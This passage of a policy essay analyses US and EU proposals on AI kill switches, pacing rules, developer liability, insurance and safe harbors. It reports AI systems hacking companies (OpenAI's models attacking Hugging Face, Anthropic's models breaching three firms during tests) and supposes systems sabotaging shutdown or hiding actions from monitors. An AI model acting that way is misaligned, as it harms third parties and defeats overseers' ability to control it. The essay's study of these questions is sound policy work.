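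The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would apply after release, when a model is already running and something has gone wrong. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it just after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, restrict or shut down their systems, and obey emergency orders from the Secretary of Homeland Security. The government would not be able to shut down a system directly.

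The bill would let the secretary act if unintended behaviour by an AI system caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. These thresholds are much lower than Anthropic's, but they apply to harm that has already happened. The secretary could also act without any injury, for example if a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hid its actions from monitors. An order would have to be proportionate, so a company might first have to disable one ability or reduce the system's computing power. Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

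Graduated orders are the bill's best feature, because officials who can impose only a total shutdown will hesitate to act on uncertain evidence. As Anadolu describes it, the bill covers a system only if the company offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. These limits are odd, because they might have excluded the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* reports that several safety organisations support the bill, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly against a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face attack supports his point. It ended about a week before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, so nobody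 could have ordered the right company to shut down the right model in time. Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop there. This objection seems less persuasive for this bill, because a duty to keep a working off switch doesn't discourage any other precaution.

A Senate bill from Republican John Kennedy would also require a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it. On 16 September, Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked an attempt to fast-track it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. That is a fair complaint about a loosely worded mandate, but the House bill mostly avoids this problem by covering only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing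 to develop and earn large revenues.

### Slowing the step to the next model

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline for legislation that goes much further than the bill his company had been circulating six weeks earlier. It has five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a link between capabilities and safety. Developers would assess a frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the standard would be "unacceptable" risk, and regulators would not have to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

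The most original proposal would make a company that trained a much more capable model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. Amodei wants people to have time to study each model before it affects its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version on itself.

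A 90-day wait would usually delay the next model by less than 90 days, because staff could keep working with older tools. If the new model would double the speed of research, 90 days of work without it would equal 45 days with it, so the next model would arrive about 45 days late. If the new model would make research ten times faster, the delay would be 81 days. The delay is therefore short when AI adds little to research and longest when AI is accelerating research sharply, which is the situation Amodei is worried about.

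The rule would be hard to write, though. It would have to define "much more capable", and a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. The wait alone also wouldn't stop the developer from selling the model, so a rival might be able to use it for AI research before the developer could. Lawmakers could fix this by applying the wait to any frontier developer that uses the model.

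Amodei's fifth principle would let the government block the release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. He suggests that an agency such as CAISI could set the thresholds, but he proposes no values. Choosing them is the hardest decision, and CAISI is already short of money.

| Proposal | What would justify action | Who could stop the model | What they could stop |
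|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | An agency, possibly only through a court | Further releases and, in extreme cases, models in use |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Operation of the system, in whole or in part |
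| Senate talks, September 2026 | A judgment that a model is unsafe; details unsettled | The government, with a court challenge afterwards | Release |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | An imminent risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage, from one of three sources | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Unacceptable risk, or capabilities that outpace safety | Regulators | Release, training and internal use |

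Some critics think even the November plan is too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of it but doubts that the risk reports, tests and audits would have any force. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy, so a company can produce one document for the law and another it takes seriously. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

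### Who decides what is safe enough

Twenty organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, asking Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set mandatory safety standards (ARI, 2026). The signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Encode and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, along with safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute. They argue that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. They also want compulsory independent evaluations before a company deploys a model, even internally.

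The letter doesn't specify who should be able to block a model or on what evidence. But it exposes a weakness in Anthropic's June framework, which lets each developer write its own safety procedures and could prevent the agency from relying on its own view of the risk. If the government set the standards, officials could check a model against a published requirement. Companies could read that requirement in advance, which would make blocking more predictable than under the June framework.

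As with audits, many of these standards don't exist yet. The government could set clear rules now for protecting model weights or containing agents during tests, but a rule on how much help with biology a model may give would be rougher, and officials would need to revise it often.

### The case against a blocking power

The Trump administration prefers to leave the decision with developers. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said that making AI safe was up to the companies and that public fear was "becoming a panic". He has also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

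Anthropic partly proved Sacks right in November, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks though no law required it. But a voluntary delay binds only the company that chooses it, and Google, which had released four frontier models since mid-October, had no obligation to wait. Amodei counters that one company breaking its promises could be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

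Opponents also argue that delay would help China. InfoCom reports that President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. In August, Sacks called a proposal for a new testing organisation a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said aviation and drug regulators take years to approve products, and that China would win if AI companies had to wait that long (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)).

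This is a serious objection to any system in which every model needs approval. It has little force against Anthropic's October draft, which requires no permission and would stop a model only in an emergency. It has more force against the waiting period, though less than against universal approval. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei told readers American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A full 90-day delay would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead, and the wait would apply again to each big advance. Amodei would protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad, so his plan depends heavily on those controls working.

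Sacks also called the November plan "regulatory capture", arguing that makers of small custom models can't absorb its fixed costs the way big labs can (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026)). The cost argument is mostly wrong, since the plan would apply only to frontier companies.

The risk of abuse is harder to dismiss. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials with the kill switch. This is unfair to the June framework, which lists safeguards against overreach, but the worry is reasonable. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that few clear limits restrain the government's power to punish AI companies, and that this endangers protected speech. Vagle (2026) argues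 in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though courts haven't settled whether weights are speech.

An administration could, for example, hold back a model because it disliked the developer's politics or how the model answered questions about the president. But refusing to pass a law doesn't remove that danger. The June suspension happened under existing powers, with no public standard and apparently no hearing. A narrow statute would reduce officials' discretion if it replaced those powers, but increase it if it merely added to them.

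### Whether the threshold is too high

Anthropic's draft guards against misuse by requiring a judge and setting a high threshold. The judge provides most of the protection, because an official acting out of spite would have to produce evidence, and the developer could answer it. The threshold adds some protection, since no judge could suspend a model for being offensive or biased, but it also excludes many cases in which an honest official would have good reason to act.

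The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion aren't the main problem, because much lower ones would let the government impose large costs to prevent fairly small harms. A two-week suspension of a model that earns $20 billion a year would cost its developer about $770 million in revenue. If the danger were a 10% chance of a $1 billion loss, the expected harm would be $100 million, and many people would think the suspension excessive. Deaths and injuries, however, shouldn't be weighed only in dollars.

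The requirement that the risk be imminent weakens the government's power more. A model that can help someone make a virus is most easily stopped before release, when no attack is under way and imminence is hardest to prove. By the time there is proof, people may have been using the model for months. If the developer has published the weights, a court order can't retrieve the copies. So the government could probably use the power to stop a model that was visibly out of control, but rarely one that was dangerous only if someone misused it.

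Congress could keep the judge and the figures but change what officials have to prove. A judge might order a 14-day hold on evidence of a *significant* risk, the word Anthropic used in June, and demand stronger evidence for each extension. A mistaken hold would last two weeks, less time than the June suspension. Congress could also restore the rule that a developer can't release a new model until it has completed its required evaluation. That would give companies a reason to cooperate with evaluators, and wouldn't require a judge to predict a catastrophe.

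## Who should pay if a frontier model causes a catastrophe?

Congress hasn't decided when an AI developer must pay for harm its model causes, so most American victims would depend on state *tort law*, the largely judge-made rules on compensation for injuries. People disagree about whether those rules make developers careful enough and whether a developer could afford to compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

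### How a victim would sue today

Suppose a criminal gets around a model's safeguards and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family could sue the developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the death through that failure.

The duty of care is probably the easiest part to establish. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers, as experts, owe a duty to their customers. The patient was not a customer, but US courts often recognise a duty to strangers when carelessness puts them in physical danger. They are much less willing to do so when a stranger has only lost money, so a supplier that lost business while the hospital was closed would probably get nothing.

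To show that the developer was careless, the family would have to rebut the defence that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. The developer could also argue that it had followed industry standards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns courts against accepting that developers can forecast the benefits of their models but not the harms. This warning applies here because frontier developers already test their models for hacking ability.

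Causation may be the hardest part. The developer could argue that the criminal's deliberate act broke the chain between the developer's conduct and the death. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the developer would then have to prove who the user was and that the user bypassed the safeguards, and possibly that the safeguards were good enough. The family would still have to show that the attack depended on the model. If the criminal could have done the same with a rival's model or ordinary hacking tools, the claim might fail. The best evidence would be the criminal's exchanges with the model. The developer might have them, but perhaps nobody would if the criminal ran an open model on a private computer.

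California law stops a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). That would help the victims of a runaway agent more than this family, whose difficulty is that a human carried out the attack.

The family could also claim that the model was a defective product. Product liability became strict in the twentieth century so that injured people wouldn't have to prove that a manufacturer was careless, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that it has drifted back towards negligence for design faults and missing warnings. A warning wouldn't have stopped the criminal, so the family would need experts to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the attack. They might also have to persuade the judge that the model is a product at all. *New legislation would apply product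 liability principles to AI* (McCarty, 2026) notes that software sold as a service has typically faced less liability.

The developer probably couldn't rely on Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, write that people generally accept that the law doesn't cover generative AI, because the company's own model helps produce the content. People are suing AI companies for defamation and wrongful death, and one suit has settled.

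Contracts can't protect the patient either. A bank that buys access to a risky model can demand a lower price or a promise of compensation, but the patient has no chance to negotiate. This is why Weil and Arnold think the case for liability is particularly strong when a model harms people who never used it.

### What strict liability would change

Under strict liability, the family would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to link the death to the model. A court could also still decide that the criminal alone was responsible, unless the law ruled that out.

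Strict liability would help more when an AI system causes harm without being told to. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's models hacked three companies during security tests. A "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In a negligence case, Anthropic and the partner could each blame the other. Strict liability would let the victims claim from Anthropic, which could then try to recover the money from its partner.

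Strict liability also covers the risk that remains after a company has been careful. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its model still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The developer would pay nothing under a negligence rule, so third parties would bear the expected loss of $10 million. Strict liability would shift that loss to the developer, which would then have to consider whether the model was worth releasing at all.

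*Acting with AI* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that strict or product liability fits when an AI system works as a limited tool and a defect in it causes harm. When a person and an AI system plan something together over a long period, the paper would have courts reconstruct who planned what. It accepts that strict liability serves victims better when the records are missing, as they could easily be after a catastrophe.

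Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that both the developers of AI agents and the companies that deploy them should face strict liability. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, his version would cover only deaths and serious physical injuries linked to an AI cyber incident. Hugging Face would get nothing under it, but Ohm also suggested letting victims sue for their losses under the federal hacking law.

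### When the harm is larger than the company

No form of liability can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and could remove the risk by spending $50 million. The expected harm is $100 million, so the precaution is worth buying. But the company can lose at most $20 billion, so it expects to pay only $20 million and will skip the precaution if it cares only about money.

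Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. It has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily, because a fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $100 million, five times what it expects to pay without insurance. If the law required it to buy the cover, and the insurer charged almost nothing once the risk was gone, spending $50 million on the precaution would save the company about $100 million in premiums.

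| The developer's situation | Expected cost without the precaution | Would it spend $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion in assets, no insurance | $20 million | No |
| The same assets plus $20 billion of insurance | $40 million | No |
| Insurance for the full $100 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| The same full insurance, but victims would win only one case in five | $20 million | No |

The last row shows why Weil and Arnold, in comments that LawAI published but did not endorse, argued that insurance won't work without liability. An insurer sets its premium by what it expects to pay out. If courts rarely make developers pay, premiums will be low however dangerous the models are, and requiring every developer to buy insurance won't change that. A safe harbor, such as the one proposed in Illinois's SB 3444, could also keep premiums low.

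The insurer also has to know whether the company took the precaution. If the premium were $100 million either way, a fully insured company would have no financial reason to spend another $50 million on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers use against this problem, including deductibles, inspections and safety conditions on the policy. It also notes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking.

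Trout therefore wants a mandate that covers only catastrophes. He would have a few major developers share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they jointly own, and would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. This would reduce the pressure to cut prices, and each developer would have a financial interest in the others' safety. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so his employer might benefit from a mandate, although he says it didn't fund the research.

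A more basic problem is how much insurers can cover. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, and the second row of the table shows that this wouldn't be enough. The US property and casualty industry has a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so one $100 billion disaster would use up about 9% of it. Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government could insure larger disasters and charge developers according to their risk, but setting those charges would still require estimating the probability of an event that has never happened.

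Insurers seem to be moving away from covering AI risks in general. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't necessarily put it in every policy, but the filings do show what worries insurers. In October 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is 0.3% of the loss in the example.

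In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Trout's figures suggest that this risk is real, although companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such filings.

The biggest developers are much richer than the company in the example. Trout thought Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion claim, but many start-ups could not. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but his figures date from mid-2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. By November 2026 its planned listing could value it at about $1.4 trillion, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic couldn't pay claims with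 its valuation, which would fall sharply after a disaster, but it could probably raise $100 billion more easily than it could have raised $20 billion in 2025.

A more valuable company can pay more in damages, but no more than it is worth. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion pandemic is an expected loss of $10 billion, but a company worth $1.4 trillion would expect to pay at most $1.4 billion of it. It would still have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a precaution.

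Weil proposed a way around the limit in a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic risk. Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, when the company could still pay. In the first example, the company escapes $80 million of the expected harm. If there is a 10% chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same weakness, an $800 million award for that accident would cover the $80 million. The idea suits warning shots like the Hugging Face attack, but the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, so a $10 million accident could hardly support an $800 million award.

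### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, was the first big political test of these ideas. The final version would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a *critical harm*. The bill defined this as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The duty would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

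Only the attorney general could sue over a breach of this duty; the bill gave victims no new right to sue. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the attorney general could also seek damages. Reasonable care is already the standard in negligence law, and the bill's real change was to let the state enforce it. Opponents nevertheless often described the bill as a radical extension of liability.

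Legislators had narrowed the bill in August 2024. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" of safety, which sounded more like a guarantee. The amendments also removed a planned state agency and the threat of perjury charges, and stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties before there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A company that adapted someone else's open model would be responsible for the result only if it spent at least $10 million adapting it.

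Several of these changes followed a July letter from Anthropic. The company wanted the state to penalise developers after a catastrophe instead of judging their safety plans beforehand, and it wanted courts to consider the quality of those plans. Anthropic already had a detailed plan, so this approach would have suited it. In August Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic wasn't certain.

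OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that Congress should deal with risks from frontier models. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving away.

Meta argued that the bill would discourage open models by making the original developer responsible for what other people did with them. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and many founders argued in a letter that the people who misuse a model should be the ones held responsible. Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against the bill. Meta released open models, and both investors backed companies that built on them.

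Eight groups, including R Street Institute, the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and TechFreedom, jointly urged a veto of California's AI safety bill and called even the amended version "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted", according to R Street's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill*.

The bill's supporters included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Elon Musk also supported it, although it would have covered his company xAI. Fei-Fei Li publicly opposed it a few weeks before Newsom chose her to help lead his working group.

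In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill considered only a model's size and cost. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions. None of these is an objection to making developers pay for the harm they cause. SB 53 later avoided the question of liability for harm by fining companies for breaching their disclosure duties.

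### Whether liability chills innovation

The AI industry's growth is some evidence against the strongest version of OpenAI's prediction. Schonander and MacCarthy note that many people credit Section 230's immunity with making the modern internet possible, but AI companies have grown very fast without similar immunity. Anthropic's share sale reportedly drew far more orders than it could fill, even though its filing warned of lawsuits over harm from its models. Investors evidently tolerate the present level of liability, but strict liability for catastrophes would be a heavier burden, and nobody has tried it.

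A better argument from opponents is that a developer may have to pay for all the harm from a model but keep only part of the benefit. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to society, the developer earns $1 billion of that, and the expected harm is $2 billion. Releasing the model would leave society $8 billion better off, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $1 billion and so wouldn't release it. A court applying negligence can take the wider benefits into account. This is a good reason to limit strict liability to catastrophic harm and leave ordinary accidents to negligence.

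Liability may also affect start-ups less than their investors claim. A company with $50 million can't lose more than that, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster means an expected loss of at most $50,000, however large the disaster. Compulsory insurance is a greater threat to small companies, since a $100 million premium would put this one out of business immediately. Lawmakers could exempt small companies by setting a training cost threshold, as SB 1047 did, but this would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

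A more serious concern is that strict liability would discourage open releases more than closed ones. Developers of open models can't monitor users or withdraw copies, and they may earn little from users to help pay for insurance. The law should discourage the open release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. But the great majority of open models can't cause a catastrophe, so liability limited to catastrophes would cost their developers little. The difficult cases arise when a university or small company can't tell whether its model could cause one.

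An American liability law might also help Chinese developers of open models, because a US court could rule against them but would struggle to collect damages. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) gives competition with China as the main reason for going slowly.

### Europe drops its liability directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made the proof easier. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful behaviour, unless the company showed otherwise. This would have helped with the causation problem the patient's family faced.

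In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Technology trade groups had called the directive unnecessary, as had Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who was drafting a European Parliament committee's opinion on it. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the directive, wanted to keep it and blamed industry lobbying for the withdrawal. Consumer and civil-society groups also opposed the withdrawal.

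The industry's argument was partly right, because the EU had just updated its Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI. Member states must apply the new rules from 9 December 2026. The rules make producers strictly liable for defects and let a court presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. They also exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

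But the new rules compensate only individuals, mainly for death, injury and damage to private property or data. A company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use them. Nor could someone who lost a job because of a biased system, though the abandoned directive might have made that kind of claim easier.

### The new American bills

Members of Congress have become much more interested in liability since 2025. Their bills differ mainly in how much a victim would have to prove.

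The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025 by a bipartisan pair of senators, would create federal product liability for AI. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on developers and deployers, and another on unfair contract terms that limit liability.

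Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a broader draft in March 2026. It would expose developers to claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, and the harms covered would include financial loss and psychological anguish. A victim wouldn't have to propose a better design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The draft covers far more than catastrophes, so the argument that liability discourages useful products applies more strongly to it.

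Two proposals followed the hacking incidents of summer 2026. One is the AI Agent Accountability Act, announced by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy. Under the bill, a developer could face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* quotes Murphy saying that company heads could face prison. Even so, the bill's standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability. It fits the Hugging Face attack fairly well, although OpenAI could argue that turning off safeguards was a reasonable way to test hacking ability.

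The other proposal is Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, listed by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties, whom contracts leave out, to sue developers. The duty of care that Stan described in the September Senate talks would revive the central idea of SB 1047 at the federal level.

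Hawley is unusual among Republicans. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that most Republicans on the subcommittee emphasised competition with China. RedState compared his bill to making carmakers pay when a robber escapes in one of their cars. The comparison fits a criminal misusing an ordinary model, but not the Hugging Face attack, which involved no outside criminal.

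### Whether liability handles uncertainty better than rules

Weil and Arnold's main argument for liability is that it doesn't require lawmakers to know in advance which precautions work. The developer chooses the precautions and pays according to the harm that occurs. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on the rule, because a developer whose model is as safe as it believes will pay little. Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon tax. Governments can't tax AI risk directly because nobody can measure it beforehand, but courts can make developers pay for the harm afterwards.

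This argument is persuasive about the choice of precautions, since a detailed rule written in 2024 would probably not have covered agents leaving messages for each other in a software service. But the risk is still uncertain under liability, and the job of estimating it passes to the developer, which may know the most about the model but also has the strongest reason to be optimistic. If the company in the worked example believed that the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, it would expect even full liability to cost only $10 million, and it would skip the $50 million precaution. Trout lists overconfidence among the industry's likely biases.

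Weil and Arnold also expect that victims can usually trace harm to a particular AI system. Hugging Face couldn't until OpenAI came forward, and a developer facing a $100 billion claim would have less reason to come forward. Liability therefore depends on incident reporting and access to records. A few precise rules, such as one on isolating agents during tests, would still be useful where the right precaution is already known.

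### A lawsuit to prevent the catastrophe

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four nonprofits want the court to act before harm occurs by immediately barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully.

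The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets a court stop unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the groups claim that the companies are creating a *public nuisance*, meaning harm to public health and enjoyment. The groups cite the recent hacking incidents and the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement about insurance. Private groups can't win damages under this law, so the suit wouldn't compensate anyone.

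The groups must also show that they have lost money or property themselves. They argue that the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case may succeed.

The order itself will be harder to get. The groups argue that the companies are violating California's policy of developing frontier AI safely, but the companies can reply that the state chose disclosure over a ban in SB 53. A judge may also think that elected officials should make a decision this large. In an earlier case, described by the plaintiff in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident wanted to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could show that it was safe. OpenAI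 argued that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's version of the article, published under the same title.

State governments are making narrower requests. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values. Florida's request seems the easiest of these to grant because it would let development continue, although the judge would have to decide who was qualified to oversee it.

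## Should testing or compliance protect anyone from lawsuits?

Several bills would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm if it follows safety rules or passes an outside assessment. People call this a safe harbor, but they also use the term for laws that protect the auditors who assess developers and for promises that protect outside researchers who test models. Protecting developers or auditors takes away an injured person's right to sue them, while protecting researchers takes away a developer's right to sue the researchers.

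### OpenAI's bill in Illinois

SB 3444, introduced in Illinois in February 2026, offered developers the most protection and required the least of them in return. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for a *critical harm*, meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

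To qualify, a developer had to publish two documents:

- A safety protocol, with high-level summaries of its tests, risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and any use of outside assessors. The developer had to follow this protocol before releasing the model.
- A transparency report, published at release, that identified the model and summarised the results of the developer's risk assessments and what it did about them.

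The developer would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that was only careless would owe the victims nothing. The requirement to follow the protocol applied only before release, so a company that promised to monitor its model for misuse and then stopped after a month might have stayed protected, unless a court found that reckless.

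The bill also had an odd cut-off at 100 people killed or seriously injured. If a careless developer's model helped a terrorist release a nerve agent, the victims could sue for negligence if there were 99 of them but not if there were 100, which would leave the developer financially better off after the larger attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed to do little to qualify. A developer that already had a similar protocol could satisfy the bill by accepting the EU's code of practice, as both companies had, or by making a suitable testing agreement with a federal agency. Complying with a similar law in another state, such as SB 53, would also have been enough. The drafting was loose here too, because accepting the code counted as complying with the whole subsection, including its ban on recklessness. A court would probably have rejected a reckless developer's claim to have complied this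 way, but victims might have had to contest it.

OpenAI said it supported the approach of Illinois bill SB 3444 because it reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", although the bill would have protected Anthropic too. Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which required public safety and child-protection plans and made developers liable for certain injuries to children.

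Two law professors also criticised SB 3444. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that liability for very dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on fault, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it gave developers almost complete protection for meeting a weak publishing requirement.

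Weil's criticism is persuasive. Suppose a developer could pay $100 billion in damages, and a careless design gives its model a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that much harm. Its expected liability is $100 million, so it has a financial reason to spend $50 million on a fix. Under SB 3444, its expected liability would be zero once it had published the documents, unless leaving the flaw in place was reckless. Trading liability for publication would be worthwhile only if publishing made developers at least as careful as the threat of lawsuits does. That seems unlikely, given how vague many safety frameworks are.

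If victims could rarely win their lawsuits anyway, the bill would have done less damage, but that would be a reason to make justified claims easier to win rather than abolish them.

SB 3444 never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. A few days later, legislators passed SB 315, the disclosure and audit law, which gives victims no new right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

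### How California's safe harbor disappeared

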